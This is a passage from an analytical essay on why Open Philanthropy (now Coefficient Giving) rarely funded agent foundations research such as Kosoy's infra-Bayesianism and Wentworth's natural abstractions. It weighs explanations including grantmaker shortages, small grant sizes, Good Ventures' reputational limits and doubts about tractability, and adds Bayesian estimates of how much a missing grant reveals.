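Open Philanthropy knew that the programmes existed. The list of research areas from its 2025 call, which Coefficient Giving still publishes, cites Kosoy's overview as an example of writing that explains and defends an agenda, and Wentworth as a critic of other people's agendas. But this does not show that Open Philanthropy had assessed the programmes. It and its staff published their detailed assessments of agent foundations in 2016 and 2017, before Kosoy and Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism and before Wentworth got his first grant to study abstraction.

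Coefficient Giving had enough money to fund this work: a $100,000 stipend is less than 0.03% of what it committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. But a grant also needs an investigator who can assess the work, a recipient who wants the money, and a donor who agrees to pay. Open Philanthropy mostly recommended grants that Good Ventures then paid for, so whether it could have funded a project depended on both organisations.

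The claim that Open Philanthropy funds what it judges best is the weakest of the four. Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down good proposals so that it can concentrate on the grants it considers most important. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that Coefficient Giving can typically offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the least valuable AI safety grants that Good Ventures still makes. If so, Good Ventures was passing over some of the best projects that Open Philanthropy knew about. Coefficient Giving published the article to recruit donors, so the estimate may be generous, and the examples mostly concern policy groups.

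Saying that Open Philanthropy "judged" a programme is also a simplification. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads its grantmaking on AI governance and policy, wrote in 2024 that its AI staff often disagree about which grants are good enough to recommend, and that they have never decided by majority vote. A programme can go without a grant because nobody on the staff took it up, even if nobody thought it was bad.

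The fourth premise holds only for direct grants, because the LTFF passed some of the large funder's money on to Kosoy and Wentworth. Even for direct grants, Kosoy's team may now be an exception.

Even if all four premises were true, they would show only that Open Philanthropy preferred other uses of its money. Any funder with a limited budget runs out of money before it reaches the end of its list, and a project just below the cutoff can still be good.

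### Too few people to judge theory

When the large funder's absence from theory was most noticeable, it was also making fewer technical grants of most other kinds. 22tom (2024), in *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, sorted Open Philanthropy's public grants by subject. Excluding grants for testing and benchmarking models, they totaled $62.1 million in 2022, $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024. The sorting relied mostly on grant titles, so it contains errors, but theory had never received enough money to account for a fall of more than 80%. A Manifund regrantor also wrote in *Why I funded PIBBSS* that large funders were moving away from interpretability as well as agent foundations.

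In 2025 Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its technical grants over the previous year or two. He was responding to a suggestion that the organisation had perhaps one full-time grantmaker for technical safety. He said that part of the problem was hiring people with the right skills.

Jake Mendel's *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025) shows how much could depend on one hire. Mendel had joined Open Philanthropy about a year before writing it, after working mostly on mathematical theory. He was the only candidate left for the job. A colleague commented that without him the team would have made fewer and less useful grants in interpretability and theory, because the colleague knew much less about those subjects.

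This is the best evidence for the staffing explanation, since it concerns theory in particular. The timing also fits, since Open Philanthropy funded Timaeus and included theoretical subjects in its 2025 call after Mendel joined. But it was expanding all of its technical grantmaking at the same time, so some of this might have happened without him.

Scott Alexander, who has evaluated applications for the SFF, raised an objection in the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a Coefficient Giving recruitment post. The SFF hires people for a month or two to direct millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. Alexander argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and if it doesn't, the SFF should stop. The post's author replied that Coefficient Giving already supported many of those groups, and that new staff would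 also spend much of their time finding gaps and recruiting founders, which takes far longer than answering applications.

For theory, another possible answer is the staff time needed to evaluate grants. The SFF and the LTFF could decide quickly because they often trusted a theorist's reputation. A funder that wants to understand the mathematics for itself, as Open Philanthropy did with MIRI's, needs far more staff time for each grant.

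But a shortage of staff is partly a choice, since a funder that considered agent foundations essential would presumably have looked harder for someone to assess it. The staffing explanation therefore weakens the evidence that the funder judged the field negatively, but does not eliminate it.

### Small grants, few applications and other donors

Mendel's figures also show why a small theory grant might not be worth investigating. The team expected to make over $140 million of grants in 2025 and had three investigators at the end of the year, which works out to roughly $900,000 per investigator per week. An investigator who spent 100 hours on one theorist, about as long as Dewey spent on MIRI's agenda, would lose two and a half weeks, enough time to arrange about $2.3 million of other grants. To justify that time, a $100,000 stipend would have to do about 23 times as much good per dollar as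 those grants. Most investigations are much shorter, but the comparison explains why a busy investigator might leave grants for difficult mathematics to other funders.

Benjamin Todd (2024), in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, thought that Open Philanthropy could easily miss individuals, urgent requests and new organisations needing less than $250,000. Its investigators sometimes respond to a small request by expanding it. Mendel describes a researcher who asked for $10,000 for computing and received $1 million to start an ambitious software verification project. A larger grant is good for a potential founder, but less useful to a mathematician who wants one salary and no employees.

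Size can't be the whole explanation, because Open Philanthropy has also given scholarships and career grants to individuals. Some theorists may simply not have applied, and there is no public record of Open Philanthropy refusing an application from Kosoy or Wentworth. Its 2021 call excluded their kind of work. *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) allowed it, asked for only 300 words at first and told people to apply even if they were unsure. But it discouraged such work by advising anyone choosing between subjects to avoid those with a higher bar, which included research on the nature of agency.

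Favaloro said that Open Philanthropy had looked into what it was missing and was "somewhat surprised" by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. Few such projects may have existed, or people with unusual projects may have learned not to ask. By May 2026 Coefficient Giving had closed one of its open calls so that its staff could spend more time creating new organisations, which gave theorists one less way to apply.

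Some researchers choose not to take Open Philanthropy's money. The Alignment Research Center avoided its grants for a time because of a conflict of interest involving Paul Christiano and one of the funder's staff. Muehlhauser said that Open Philanthropy had funded the centre before and would do so again if it needed the money. The gap in funding was therefore not a judgment on the centre's theory.

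Open Philanthropy may also have thought other donors were funding theory adequately. The recruitment post's author gave several reasons why a group that Coefficient Giving rates well might still be short of money. The group might want other donors, its latest request might be waiting for an investigator, or Coefficient Giving might have funded it too recently to look again. It might also have good uses for more money, but none better than the alternatives.

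None of these reasons fits Kosoy or Wentworth especially well. Most apply to groups that Coefficient Giving already supports. Researchers on one-year grants were not obviously well funded, and Open Philanthropy had treated the lack of other donors as a reason to fund MIRI.

### Limits set by Good Ventures

Oliver Habryka gave a very different explanation in 2024, writing that Good Ventures had become much more worried about its reputation and had stopped supporting whole groups of people and ideas, including groups whose other work was cost-effective. He said he would be "very surprised" if Wentworth could still get funding from Open Philanthropy. He thought it would also refuse Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, both known for their work on agent foundations.

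Habryka was in a good position to hear about such decisions, but he wasn't neutral, because his own organisation, Lightcone, was among those he said could no longer get the money. He was confident about the overall trend but warned that he was speculating about people's motives.

Muehlhauser confirmed part of this account, saying that Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He thought Habryka had exaggerated the restriction, and said Good Ventures was among the most flexible of the AI donors Open Philanthropy advised. Open Philanthropy could recommend projects to more than 20 other donors when Good Ventures wasn't suitable.

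They also disagreed about how much that helped. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, so a project it refused would usually go without funding. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, particularly for his own team, but that team works on policy, and he gave no figure for technical research.

Nothing in their exchange suggests that Good Ventures had a rule against mathematics. At the end of 2024, Todd listed the kinds of work that Good Ventures had stopped funding, but he put most agent foundations work in a separate group of projects that Open Philanthropy had decided were not good enough "for whatever reason". This suggests that any obstacle to funding agent foundations came mainly from Open Philanthropy's assessment.

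Wentworth might be a partial exception, because his 2025 SFF award went through Lightcone. If Good Ventures was unwilling to pay Lightcone, he would have needed another fiscal sponsor, an inconvenience that could hardly have stopped a funder who badly wanted to support him. Coefficient Giving now funds Garrabrant and Demski's work at Resolution, so whatever once prevented it from funding them no longer applies.

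### Signs of a real negative judgement

Coefficient Giving's 2025 call contains the clearest recent evidence of a negative judgement. The funder was willing to consider foundational research on agency, such as how to identify an agent or separate its goals from its beliefs, but warned that progress had been extremely difficult and far removed from real AI systems. It said the subject had "exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability".

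In the same passage, Open Philanthropy admitted that it might not have the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. It used almost identical words about designing more transparent AI models, which is experimental work. So the doubt was genuine, but it wasn't unique to theory.

An older and more detailed judgement comes from Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's technical safety work in 2017. He put the chance that a mature version of MIRI's agent foundations research would significantly help people build aligned AI at about 10%. He had several reasons:

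- Dewey knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped to fix or explain a real AI system.
- Few AI researchers outside MIRI supported the work, even among those who took the risks seriously.
- Training AI systems to reason in ways that people approve of looked more promising, and might leave little for agent foundations to add.

A shortage of grantmakers can't explain this assessment, because Dewey thought MIRI could use more money without much help from them. He was still ambivalent about funding its expansion.

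He did want the existing work to continue. Other funders were likely to neglect it, and he considered a 10% chance of helping worth some money. He also took seriously that thoughtful people at MIRI disagreed with him. So someone can want a grant to go to research they think will probably fail, and we can't infer a funder's opinion of the research from the grant alone.

Dewey recognised that outside support is an imperfect measure of research quality. He thought MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, although few professional philosophers had taken it up, which he blamed on social and communication problems. He considered the same explanation for the lack of outside support for agent foundations but found it less convincing, partly because the reviewers had generally understood the papers.

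His complaint about practical results still applies to infra-Bayesianism and natural abstractions, since neither has fixed a problem in a large AI system. His comparison with other research is harder to apply to them, because both programmes developed after he made it. The most plausible explanation for Open Philanthropy's absence is that it doubted agent foundations and, for years, had too few people who could judge whether the newer work warranted the same doubts.

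### How much a missing grant should change anyone's mind

Muehlhauser wrote in 2024 that people cannot tell why Open Philanthropy declined to fund someone just from knowing that it did. He added that most of the guesses he had heard were wrong, and that Open Philanthropy very often turned down work it considered good or important.

This is a sensible warning against guessing, but refusals must carry some information about quality. Otherwise Open Philanthropy would refuse strong and weak proposals equally often, and there would be little point in investigating them. The information can be very slight, though. If a funder refuses 98% of weak proposals and 90% of strong ones, each refusal multiplies the odds that a proposal is weak by only 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09.

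The same method works when nobody knows whether a researcher applied. Suppose that a programme gets no grant with probability 0.95 if Open Philanthropy judges it poor. If Open Philanthropy judges it good but generally leaves such work to others, the probability is 0.8. The absence of a grant then multiplies the odds of a poor judgement by:

0.95 / 0.8 ≈ 1.19

Someone who began at 50% should move to about 54%.

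Rough guesses about what a grant requires give a figure close to 0.8. Perhaps there is a 50% chance that an investigator can assess the work, a 70% chance that the researcher wants the money and asks for it, and a 60% chance that nobody else seems better placed to pay. If a grant needs all three, its probability is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.21, so even work that Open Philanthropy likes would go without a grant 79% of the time.

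If hiring a specialist raises the chance of finding a suitable investigator from 50% to 90%, the probability that good work receives no grant falls to 0.62. The absence of a grant then multiplies the odds against the work being good by 1.53, enough to move someone from 50% to 60% confidence that it is not good. The absence of a direct grant to Wentworth since Mendel joined is therefore more informative than the absence of one before.

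It is easy to overrate a large funder's long absence as evidence. Five independent decisions, each with a factor of 1.19, would multiply the odds by about 2.4, but if the same missing expertise caused all five, the later years add almost no evidence.

A grant would be much stronger evidence than its absence. On the original figures, Open Philanthropy funds 20% of the work it likes and 5% of the work it doesn't, so a grant multiplies the odds of a favourable judgement by four. That factor could be too high, since Open Philanthropy funded MIRI despite strong reservations.

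All of these numbers concern the funder's opinion, and the evidence about the merit of the research is weaker still. If Open Philanthropy judges such research correctly 70% of the time, someone who starts out thinking a programme has a 50% chance of being poor should raise that to 70% on learning for certain that Open Philanthropy judged it poor. Learning only that Open Philanthropy made no grant would, with the original figures, raise it to about 52%, which tells that person practically nothing about the mathematics.

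### What would be stronger evidence

A written review would be far more useful, because readers could check its reasons against the theorems. Suppose a competent reviewer criticises 80% of poor programmes and 30% of good ones. A critical review then multiplies the odds that the work is poor by about 2.7, which raises a 50% probability to 73%. Open Philanthropy published such reviews of MIRI's work. An equally confident conclusion about Kosoy's regret bounds, or about Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, would require a similar review.

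Rejected applications would help too, if the funder recorded when and why it rejected them. A refusal after two months of questions from someone who understood the mathematics would deserve much more weight than one based on 300 words, which might mean only that the subject wasn't a priority. It would also help to know how many theorists applied, and whether their success rate differed from that of experimenters asking for similar amounts.

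Applicants might not want their failed applications published, but totals by subject and stage would answer most of the question without naming anyone. Open Philanthropy's critics could also use these totals to check whether theorists were being refused or had stopped applying.

### Who should pay for speculative theory

Critics of Open Philanthropy, the large funder, think it has neglected the part of alignment research that the rest depends on. It seemed to one critic that Open Philanthropy planned to use methods that researchers can test on today's models to make a roughly human-level AI reasonably safe, then ask that AI to solve the rest of alignment. He objected that nobody yet knows how to state the problem precisely enough for a correct-looking answer to be safe, and working that out requires theory.

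The critic also thought that a funder this large distorts the field. Others assume that it has technical research covered, and people who would rather do theory take experimental jobs because those are the jobs that pay. He had recently met two people who had more or less burned out for this reason. Two cases are weak evidence about a whole field, but the incentive is plausible.

Open Philanthropy accepted much of this argument. It said in its 2025 call that many current safety methods would probably break down as AI systems moved far beyond human ability. It wanted "fundamental research toward a more principled theory" of how such systems behave, and compared this theory to the tested theories behind nuclear power plants and rockets.

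The disagreement is mainly about which theory to fund. Coefficient Giving prefers experiments wherever they can answer a question about today's models, and reserves theory for questions that experiments can't settle, such as how a model would behave on every possible input. It asks theorists to check that real networks don't commonly violate the theory's assumptions. Much of agent foundations would fail that test because it studies ideal agents that nobody has built.

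Nate Soares of MIRI defended that kind of work in a reply to Dewey. He feared that AI developers could make mistakes early on that would be very hard to correct later, as the designers of the programming language C did in the early 1970s. They made the small decision to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and this was still causing security flaws decades later. Dewey expected that if such mistakes were common, some would show up in weaker systems first, giving researchers time to notice that they needed better foundations, but he admitted that some failures might appear only in very capable systems.

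Defenders of the present arrangement can accept that theory matters and still think small funders should pay for most of it. Jack Lewars's *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026) argues that the same organisation should rarely assess both $100 million grants and $100,000 ones, because they need different timetables, checks and attitudes to risk. Several independent funders are also less likely to share a blind spot. Lewars acknowledges that he would benefit if donors took this advice, since he advises donors and runs his own fund.

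Coefficient Giving has described one such blind spot. Open Philanthropy was slow to act on its view that better AI models had made technical safety research more valuable, and was glad a smaller fund had been paying for some of that research in the meantime.

More funders also mean more chances for one of them to support something harmful, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If five funders each independently have a 5% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one funds it is 23%. This is a serious concern for a political campaign that could backfire. It matters less for most agent foundations work, where a mistake usually just wastes a salary, though a theory that explained why deep learning works might also make AI more capable.

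The stronger objection is that small funders may not have enough money. Todd estimated that many of the groups without access to Good Ventures' money had to meet a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times as high in the SFF's 2024 round. His estimate covers many kinds of work, not only theory. If it is roughly right, leaving a subject to small funders meant that some projects went unfunded despite being better than ones Good Ventures was paying for.

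Todd hoped that small donors would find promising organisations and pass them on to Open Philanthropy to expand. Timaeus followed that path. But a theorist whose work never starts to look like an organisation, or never produces a prediction about a real network, may find no larger funder to take over, and would then depend on small grants indefinitely.

Regranting could help without requiring Coefficient Giving's staff to become experts in every theory. A reader of Mendel's post who had criticised the funder spoke to it three times. He came away thinking it could fund this kind of work, but that most of its grantmakers didn't understand the hardest parts of alignment well enough to choose such work. He sent the funder the names of about ten people who did understand them. Many of these people didn't want to give up research for a grantmaking job, but would consider regranting alongside their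 research.
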